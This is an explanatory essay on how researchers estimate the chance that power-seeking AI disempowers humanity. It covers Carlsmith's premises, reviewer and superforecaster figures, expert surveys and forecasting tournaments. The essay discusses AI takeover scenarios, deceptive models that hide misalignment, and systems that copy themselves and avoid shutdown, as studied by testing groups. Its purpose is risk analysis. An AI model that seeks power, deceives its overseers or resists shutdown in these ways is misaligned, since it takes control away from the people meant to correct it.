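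These estimates stop at disempowerment rather than extinction, so they don't address the dispute about whether an AI could physically kill everyone. Estimating the probability of extinction this way requires a seventh step, the chance that everyone dies given the other six. If that chance is 50%, Carlsmith's original total gives a 2.6% probability of extinction. A reader who found the RAND study persuasive and chose 5% would get about 0.26%.

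### How much depends on understanding the systems

The third premise depends most directly on developers not understanding the systems they have built. If they understood them better, they could more easily tell a safe system from one that only looked safe.

Halving the probability of the third premise to 20% lowers the total to 2.6%, and doubling it to 80% raises the total to 10.3%. Halving any other premise's probability would have the same effect, since the total is proportional to each of them. Only the third and fifth can be doubled, because the others are above 50%. Raising the sixth to 100% would add less than a third of a percentage point to the total.

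Better understanding would probably also make later premises less likely. A misaligned system can behave well long after its release, and people who could detect the misalignment might remove the system before it did a trillion dollars of damage, or at least before it spread everywhere. If better tools halved the probability of the third premise, and also cut the fourth from 65% to 45% and the fifth from 40% to 30%, the total would be 1.3%, half the result of changing the third alone.

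Those cuts are invented, and Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt that interpretability would achieve them. Even someone who knows how a system's parts work might be unable to predict what it will do if it thinks far better than people and considers options no person would. He also doubts that the market will force companies to wait for interpretability tools.

### What the reviewers made of it

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to go through the argument and give their own probabilities. Its *Alignment report reviewer questions* explains that even rough probabilities are better than words like "plausible". The twelve reviewers whose numbers are public gave overall probabilities from 0.00002% (one in five million) to more than 77%, and half gave 2% or less.

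Nate Soares gave the highest total. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he shortened the argument to three premises and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. He thinks that a system with good enough reasoning could design microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. He also thinks that a system with 90% of the necessary understanding would not achieve 90% of the effect, so he expects people to get little useful warning. Carlsmith replied that early aircraft flew only a few hundred feet and improved gradually, and he saw no clear reason why AI-designed technology should be different. Soares's hope of survival rested mostly on AI taking longer to arrive than he expected.

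The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave 65%. His median date for APS systems was 2030, and he saw many ways in which the world might get no suitable warning. Ben Garfinkel, who gave 0.4%, expected APS systems to arrive later and thought developers might easily select for systems that do not seek power. The philosopher David Wallace, who gave 2%, suspected that people will need to understand an AI's goals to build an APS system. If he is right, the ignorance behind the third premise will largely disappear as people learn to build such systems.

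Another philosopher, David Thorstad, gave the lowest total, putting the third premise at 0.1% and the fifth at 0.5%. Twenty-one superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, also went through the report in 2023.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
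| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. They thought it fairly likely that people would build powerful systems that were hard to align, but unlikely that this would end in humanity losing control. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards their view, because their written arguments had not persuaded him.

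### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this way of estimating tends to produce numbers that are too low, and he named the mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 2% chance, about what six stages at 50% each would give. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that, by the same logic, Trump should still have had only a 25% chance after passing the first four stages. Prediction markets gave him a 75% chance at about that point.

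Yudkowsky mainly objects to how Silver handled the conditional probabilities. In a passage quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he suggests that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates in the spring, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already won the earlier contests and was therefore a stronger candidate than Silver had thought. The traveller who counts the train twice makes the same sort of error.

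People also dislike giving very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 80% will give any six-step story at most a 26% chance and any ten-step story at most 11%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps. But if the same person is asked about six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, they will put survival at 26% at most, and catastrophe at 74% or more. Soares thinks this second list is more natural. Eli Lifland, a reviewer who gave 30%, similarly complained that the report focuses on how the world might avoid a catastrophe, when it should focus on how the world might reach a state in which one is very unlikely.

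The multiplication is valid, but the numbers that go into it may be too low, a problem Carlsmith anticipated. He states each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and he checked his result by redoing the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He also reversed the premises so that they described things going well. This is a fairly weak check, as he more or less says himself, because he had grown used to the six premises and was trying to keep his answers consistent.

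The other complaint is that a single chain leaves out alternative routes to catastrophe, such as developers accidentally releasing a dangerous system that did not look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith agrees, and calls his result a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. He thinks such routes would add a percentage point or two. Soares would add more, mainly for accidental releases and for surprises that nobody has listed.

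A few of the reviews give Yudkowsky some support. Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median total was 1%. They also put the chance of human-level AI by 2070 at 40% and, if it came, the chance of an existential catastrophe from it by 2200 at 6%, which together give 2.4%. Multiplying the six premises gives the lower figure in all three comparisons, but each gap could have another explanation. Kokotajlo's total could include routes outside the six premises, medians taken from a group need not multiply to the group's median total, and 2200 leaves much more time for a catastrophe than 2070.

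Silver's forecast is not very good evidence either. Trump's nomination surprised many people, and an event given a 2% chance will sometimes happen. Arbital accepts that Silver may have been right to start low. His clearer mistake was in the chances his forecast implied for later, once Trump had started winning.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the premises themselves. He argues that the third and fourth rely on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power helps with almost any goal and that agents with many different goals will therefore seek it. He accepts that power is useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To argue that AI will cause a catastrophe, one therefore has to show that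 AI systems would care so little about everything else that they would disempower humanity to gain power. One also has to show that they would want a great deal of power, since most people want money but few try to rule the world.

People usually fill this gap by saying that the systems will be misaligned. Thorstad thinks this term is too broad, since a system that put slightly too much weight on people drinking green tea would also be misaligned. He also thinks the known examples of training gone wrong are far too mild to fill it. In one, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Such agents are very simple, whereas a language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. Thorstad told GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine itself a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible.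 He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, and it refused for the right reasons.

That experiment doesn't show much, because a deceptive model would know the right answer too. The philosopher Toby Ord said in *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, that language models have read an enormous amount about human values, so the difficulty is now making them care about those values rather than informing them.

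Thorstad's objection is stronger when he asks for a positive argument. Alexander Turner and colleagues have proved that, in a certain mathematical model, most goals favour keeping one's options open. Thorstad argues that this does not establish a catastrophe either, and wanting to keep your options open is certainly very different from wanting to disempower humanity. Carlsmith has since conceded that the relevant part of his report is more a list of difficulties than a direct argument that systems will be misaligned in the situations they actually meet.

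Replacing Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise with Thorstad's 0.1% lowers the total from 5% to 0.013%. Thorstad generally holds that a strong and implausible claim deserves more than a trivial probability only if someone backs it with extensive argument. His critics answer that people disagree about which claims are implausible. A credence of 0.1% means near certainty that safe systems will not be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look safe. Someone who starts from the fact that developers can't yet read a model's goals could fairly ask for an argument for that near certainty. The lack of a good case for 40% is a reason to choose a lower number, but it doesn't by itself justify one as low as 0.1%.

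Yudkowsky and Thorstad could both be right. People may assign too little probability to the later steps of a long argument even when they assign far too much to one of the early steps.

### Ord's one in ten

Ord's estimate is older than Carlsmith's. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in ten, compared with one in 30 for pandemics and one in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war. He explained that he starts from the view of the expert community, which gave AI agents about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. Dividing one in ten by one in two implies a risk of about one in five if such agents arrive, but Ord did not publish the steps that lead to that figure.

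Toby Ord warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, so his one-in-ten estimate represents a range of about 3% to 30%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his request that readers treat the numbers only as the right order of magnitude, and raises the concern that readers will anchor on them anyway.

Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% covers the 49 years to 2070. The same yearly risk over a century would come to 9.9%, close to Ord's one in ten. The agreement means less than it seems to, because the yearly risk is unlikely to be constant and the two estimates are not independent. Carlsmith borrowed his definition of existential catastrophe from Ord, and he says that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. His estimate does have the practical advantage that a critic can say which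 premise is wrong, while a critic of Ord's can do little more than offer another number.

In his 2024 talk, Ord said that none of his estimates had changed much and that the overall picture for AI was mixed, because governments had begun to take the risk seriously but the largest technology companies were now racing one another. He was partly reassured by the shift from game-playing programs, which try to beat an opponent, to language models, which are not agents unless people make them so. He expected that people would be able to do this, and they since have, so the shift is less reassuring now.

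## What do AI researchers answer when they are surveyed?

Carlsmith admits that most of the people he discusses AI risk with were already worried about it. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) covers a much wider group. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, inviting people because they had published AI research, whatever they thought of the risk. In the 2024 wave, which AI Impacts did not publish until September 2026, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

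People often misquote this result. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a report by the Washington State broadcaster TVW, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the median view as roughly "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all if we keep building it". The researchers had answered a broader question, which covered disempowerment as well as extinction and did not include the condition "if we keep building it".

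### Who gets an invitation

The 2023 wave had the most respondents. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers at six leading AI research venues, including the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. They found email addresses for 20,066 people, but 1,607 of the addresses failed. Of the remaining people, 2,778 (15%) answered. In 2016 and 2022 they had invited only NeurIPS and ICML authors. Adding four venues seems to have changed the results little, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample had very similar opinions to the sample as a whole.

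The survey team tried to get answers from people with no interest in AI risk. They told invitees only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". In a pilot, they offered $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered it to everyone.

A typical respondent therefore knows how to do AI research but has no special knowledge of its dangers. Only about one in ten said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Some safety researchers do take part, including Neel Nanda, one of the respondents who let Grace and colleagues print their names.

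### Three versions of one question

At the end of the survey, each respondent gets one of three questions at random. All three begin "What probability do you put on" and concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the rest of the wording:

- The *general question* is about "future AI advances causing" this outcome.
- The *control question* is about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" it.
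- The *100-year question* repeats the general question and adds "within the next 100 years".

In 2023, half of the respondents got the general question and a quarter got each of the others. Everyone also got a *long-run question*. They had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

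Each of the last four columns gives the median answer, followed by the mean where there is one.

| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | Long-run question: "extremely bad" | General question | Control question | 100-year question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | above 15% | 5% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 738 | above 11% | 5%; 14% | 5%; 15.7% | 10%; 20.5% | not asked |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5%; 9% | 5%; 16.2% | 10%; 19.4% | 5%; 14.4% |
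| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | – | 10%; 18.3% | – | – |

The 2016 median comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and AI Impacts says the response rate in 2016 was somewhat higher than in 2023. We can infer the minimum response rate for 2022 because Grace and colleagues invited more than three times as many people in 2023. The 2024 results come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, which gives a separate figure only for the general question.

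The means are much higher than the medians because some people give very high answers. For example, the answers 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 70% have a median of 5% and a mean of about 17%. The real answers are similarly spread out. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to the 2023 general question ran from 0% to 70%. Because answers vary so much, the median of 5% is a poor guide to what any one researcher thinks.

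The median answer to the control question was double that of the general question. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so a consistent person would give it the same probability as the general question or a lower one. Each respondent was randomly assigned only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But a gap as large as the one in 2023, when the means differed by 3.2 percentage points, would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred surveys, and the 2022 answers differ in the same direction. The change in wording raised the answers, perhaps because mentioning loss of control brings a particular story to mind and makes the outcome easier to imagine.

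Adding a time limit made less difference. The mean answer was 14.4% for the 100-year question and 16.2% for the general question, a gap small enough to be chance. Taken literally, the answers mean that researchers expect most of the risk to come within a century, though some respondents may have paid little attention to the limit.

All three questions group extinction with disempowerment, so each answer, like a p(doom), is only an upper limit on the respondent's probability of extinction.

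### Why the median doubled

For the 2024 wave, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 responses, according to Portfolio. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms that number. (The same page describes the wave as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is hard to square with the 2,778 respondents of 2023.)

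The median answer to the general question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median can double after a small shift in opinion because people tend to answer in round numbers. If most answers near the middle are either 5% or 10%, the median stays at 5% until half of the respondents say 10% or more, and then it jumps. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general question gave at least 10%, so only a few more had to do so in 2024.

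The direction of earlier changes also depends on the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome on the long-run question fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean answer to the general question rose by half a percentage point. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, so the results could be quoted as evidence either that it had frightened researchers or that it had reassured them.

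Across all three versions of the extinction question, 51% of the 2024 respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The commentator Richard Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the lowest quarter of answers were 1% or lower. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. This slightly overstates the disagreement, since most respondents agree that the chance is too large to ignore, but the survey shows no consensus that an outsider could defer to.

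In one passage, Grace and colleagues write that between 41% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave a probability "greater than 10%", but their abstract and chart show that this figure includes people who answered exactly 10%. Because respondents often choose round numbers, the share who answered more than 10% could be a good deal lower.

### Whether people will know an AI's reasons

AI Impacts also asked about our failure to understand AI systems, which is the first step in the argument for extinction. In 2023 it asked 912 respondents whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a system's choices. Knowing the true reasons meant that the AI would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way people could understand, even if the decision was bad.

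Most respondents were doubtful. In the journal version of the paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published under the same title in 2025, 26% called it very unlikely (a chance below 10%) and 35% called it unlikely (10–40%). A fifth saw about even odds, 15% thought it likely and 5% very likely.

Respondents were more hopeful about 2043, giving about even odds that people will be able to trust at least some leading systems to explain their actions accurately. The later date allows fifteen more years of research, but the question is also easier because a few unusually open systems would count as "some". A respondent could therefore answer the two questions differently while holding the same view of interpretability.

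The researchers also thought that AI systems in 2043 would be hard to predict. More than 80% expected at least some to find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% expected some to surprise people often. Taking actions to attain power was the only one of the eleven traits in the question that the median respondent thought less likely than not. The superforecasters who read Carlsmith's report had similar doubts about a takeover.

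The survey gives only limited support to the idea that researchers should change careers because of this risk. AI Impacts showed some respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than those other problems. On a separate question, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

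Seventy percent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and Portfolio puts the share at 72% for 2024. AI Impacts defined safety research as research aimed mainly at reducing the potential risks of AI systems, so a respondent could want more of it because of discrimination or fraud, without thinking about extinction.

### The people who did not answer

In 2023, 85% of the researchers with working email addresses did not take part, and in 2024 about 90% did not. If these non-respondents are less worried than the people who answered, the published numbers are too high. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the general question gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If only half that share of non-respondents would have done so, the share among everyone invited would be 27%.

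Grace defends the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ* by citing an analysis of 199 surveys. Their median response rate was 26%, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect around 10%, so ESPAI's response rate is normal for its size. That is a fair answer to anyone who says the survey was badly run, but we still don't know what the 85% who didn't respond think.

Her evidence on people dropping out partway through is better. AI Impacts gave each 2023 respondent one of three versions of the question, and about 95% answered the version they were given. Only about a quarter answered the 100-year version, and some critics wrongly assumed that the rest had skipped the question. Even if everyone who left early or skipped the question had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%.

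Grace also has good evidence against the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take the survey. She looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning that the topic had come up in a few conversations at most. Their median was also 5%, so AI safety enthusiasts cannot be responsible for the headline figure. However, many of the answers behind that figure came from people who had hardly considered the question before the survey.

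Researchers who think the subject is silly might also recognise AI Impacts and delete the email. Grace knows of a few cases. A very small informal poll suggested that this might explain about 10% of non-responses, though she doubts it. Even if 10% of non-respondents did have this reason and would all have answered 0%, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which was still 5% in 2023. This assumes that the other non-respondents would have answered as the respondents did.

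The 2024 median of 10% is less secure. Only 51% of respondents across the three questions gave 10% or more, so a correction of the same size would lower the median to below 10%, perhaps back to 5%. A careful summary of the series is that the median researcher gives somewhere from 5% to 10%.

The known biases push the estimates in different directions. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on. Those researchers know the newest systems best, and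 Hubinger's post suggests that some of them are more worried than the median respondent. But they also work in an industry that depends on people continuing to build AI, and nobody has surveyed them in the same way.

### Wording, money and expertise

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) reports that critics of the survey object to framing the question around extinction, because doing so already promotes the idea of a threat. They also connect the survey with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to benefit people as much as possible and has come to treat AI as being as dangerous as nuclear weapons. In their view, this focus distracts from the harm AI does now through discrimination, loss of privacy and poor treatment of workers.

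AI Impacts answers the complaint about framing partly by pointing to its survey design. It asks about extinction-level outcomes in four ways, and in 2023 the medians were all 5% or 10%. About half of the respondents also answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. The result therefore does not depend on one loaded phrase. The design is a weaker answer to the broader objection, because all four versions have respondents put a number on extinction, and someone who had never thought about it may feel that answering 0% would be rash. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that formats AI Impacts did not try can shift answers far more.

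Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please donors. She adds that much of the survey's budget pays respondents, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing one bias only to introduce another. Easy funding is not very reassuring, since it may come from people who already care about the risk. The survey's methods offer better protection. Grace and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and published the questions, and AI Impacts has since released a reanalysis of the 2023 results with its code, so critics can check for bias themselves.

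The critics and AI Impacts largely agree about the respondents' forecasting skill. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in prediction, and that subject experts have often forecast badly. The survey's own results are an example. In 2024, according to Portfolio, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so these should be nearly the same event, but the dates are 56 years apart, and Grace and colleagues don't know why.

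Grace still thinks the guesses are worth having. The survey results disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Governments also have to act on some guess, and she would rather it came from many informed people than from whoever is in charge. Both points justify taking the risk seriously, whether the median is 5% or 10%. Multiplying that number by the value of eight billion lives to compare careers requires more precision than Grace claims.

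### Other groups give other answers

Survey results can depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people concerned with such risks, 59 attendees estimated the risk by 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%. About a quarter of the 2024 ESPAI respondents gave 25% or more, so a typical summit attendee would be among the most worried quarter of AI researchers. Attendees have probably thought about the risk for longer than most researchers, which may have raised their estimates. But people who give high estimates are also more likely to work on the risk and attend such a summit, and the survey cannot separate these two effects.

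Even similar groups can give different answers. A 2019 survey covered researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the same two venues ESPAI used at first, and 524 of the 2,652 people contacted took part. Their median probability for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 2%, compared with ESPAI's steady 5%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that the question was similar but not identical. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target group answered, and they could have taken "plausible" to mean anything from 1% to 50%.

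A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues got answers from more than 4,000 AI researchers. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. This seems at first to contradict ESPAI. Grace considers the survey's methods worse than her own. Its response rate was 4%, the authors chose whom to invite by a process she finds opaque, and they apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys. AI Impacts itself removed 23% of its 2024 responses, but said it had invited those people by mistake.

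The two results can both be accurate. A person can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still name misinformation as their main concern, because misinformation is already happening. ESPAI's respondents gave similar answers when AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. In 2024, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 43% to 46% for powerful AI systems with the wrong goals.

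Still, 3% is surprisingly low if half the field gives a 10% chance to extinction or something like it. Most people who believed that would probably mention it before less serious problems. Some researchers may think the catastrophe is too distant to worry about now. Others may have answered 10% to mean only that they couldn't rule it out. The second group's answers should carry much less weight in choosing a career, but we can't tell from the survey how large that group is.

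*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a *Delphi* study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. The 272 experts, from around the world, each picked the three risks out of 24 that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% picked, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so the experts agreed to some extent, but no single risk dominated.

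This study also produced a 10% estimate, which is easy to confuse with ESPAI's. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the experts saw a 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm within five years unless people introduced more safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths would be horrific, but more than 99.9% of humanity would survive. The financial threshold is lower still, since Hurricane Katrina, which Carlsmith uses as a comparison, did more than $100 billion of damage on its own. The experts could therefore be right about this 10% even if the probability of extinction were close to zero.

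The 2024 ESPAI answers were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and more recent opinion is harder to find. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published on AI. Of these, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and only 9.7% expected it to be extremely bad. The sample is small, and "a major risk" is again much weaker than extinction.

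Kauk asked 241 AI models ESPAI's general question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. He does not treat this as independent evidence. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and their training data probably included ESPAI's published results. Some researchers who answered 5% or 10% may also have been repeating a number they had seen, since three earlier waves of the survey had received plenty of press coverage by December 2024.

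## Why do informed people disagree so widely?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gave superforecasters and experts several months to challenge one another, and they disagreed almost as much at the end as at the beginning. A lack of debate may therefore explain little of the disagreement among AI researchers in the ESPAI survey, even though they fill in the questionnaire alone and many have hardly thought about extinction before they reach that question.

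### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts from June to October 2022. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The other experts worked on nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change or long-run risks in general.

Tournament organisers can't wait until 2100 to see whose forecasts were right, and they couldn't pay a prize after an extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such slow feedback makes ordinary forecasting tournaments a poor fit for the subject. For questions beyond 2030, the Institute therefore used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and those who predicted this best got the highest scores.

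The Institute also gave prizes for good written explanations. Its recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would persuade others to change their views in the right direction. Participants worked first alone and then in teams, and superforecasters and experts exchanged views only in the later stages. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to the same good predictions.

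Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
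| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

ESPAI's 5% to 10% covers more outcomes than the AI experts' 3%, although the figures look close, because ESPAI also counts cases where an AI takes control and leaves people alive.

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI is 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, 37 times by 2050, and 8 times by 2100. The ratio shrinks for later dates, so part of their disagreement is about how soon AI could cause extinction.

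Superforecasters and experts also seem to disagree less about whether a catastrophe would end in extinction than about whether AI will kill hundreds of millions of people in the first place. Judging by the ratio of each group's median forecasts for extinction and catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters give a catastrophe very roughly an 18% chance of ending in extinction, and experts 25%. Some teams argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down the millions of people who live in remote places, while others, like Soares, argued that it might make the whole planet uninhabitable.

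Expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only a small part of the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) arrives by 2070, meaning AI that can cheaply replace all human labour or that changes the world as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. This reduced the ratio between the two medians from about nine to six. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% for the superforecasters and 7% for the experts.

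Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reports that months of discussion produced "minimal convergence of beliefs". Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been sifting the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, with little risk of being proved wrong soon. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. However, someone who honestly expects the danger to come from much more capable systems would also forecast this way.

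People who were good at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates. Among the top fifth of these predictors, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because only five AI experts made the top fifth, and the superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may know. Karger and colleagues also found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried everyone else was, which would lower their scores whether or not they are right about AI.

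The two groups were much closer on what to do. When the Institute asked them to divide the time of 100 new researchers among the various risks, both gave AI the largest share, and they did the same with an extra $10,000. The one exception was in the survey after the tournament, where the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second when asked to allocate $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything. Hadshar suggests that they see AI risk as underfunded at present. A 0.38% chance of extinction was evidently enough for them to want more people working on it.

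### Eight weeks between sceptics and the concerned

The Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with 22 people it had picked because they disagreed. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The eleven people in the concerned group were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Because the Institute chose participants this way, the gap between the groups was far wider than in the tournament and doesn't show how experts in general divide.

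*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by the Forecasting Research Institute, also asked a slightly different question. It defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Many kinds of permanent disempowerment would not meet that definition.

For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate explains only part of the concerned group's change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice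 of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so poor understanding of the other side doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the journal version of the study, presents it as a test of the limits of *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents investigate their disagreement together.

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would usually be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that the answer should narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about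 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

That sounds feeble, but there is a limit to how much anyone can expect a single question to move them. If $D$ is the catastrophe and $C$ is one answer to the crux, a consistent person's credences satisfy

$$P(D) = P(C)\,P(D \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(D \mid \text{not } C).$$

The Institute gives the example of a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring development. If it happens, they drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, they rise to 29.7%. A sceptic at 1% might see a 20% chance of something alarming. If it happens, they rise to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, they drop to 0.4%. The two would end up fairly close together only if both developments happened. Most of the time, each would become slightly surer of what they already thought.

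The two groups also differed in what would most change their minds. For the concerned participants it was mostly progress in alignment, and for the sceptics it was mostly lethal technologies and AI systems visibly seeking power in harmful ways. Theoretical arguments generally didn't persuade the sceptics, but they said real demonstrations would. This year's break-in at Hugging Face comes closer to such a demonstration than anything they had seen in 2023, although hacking a website is not the same as resisting shutdown. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects.

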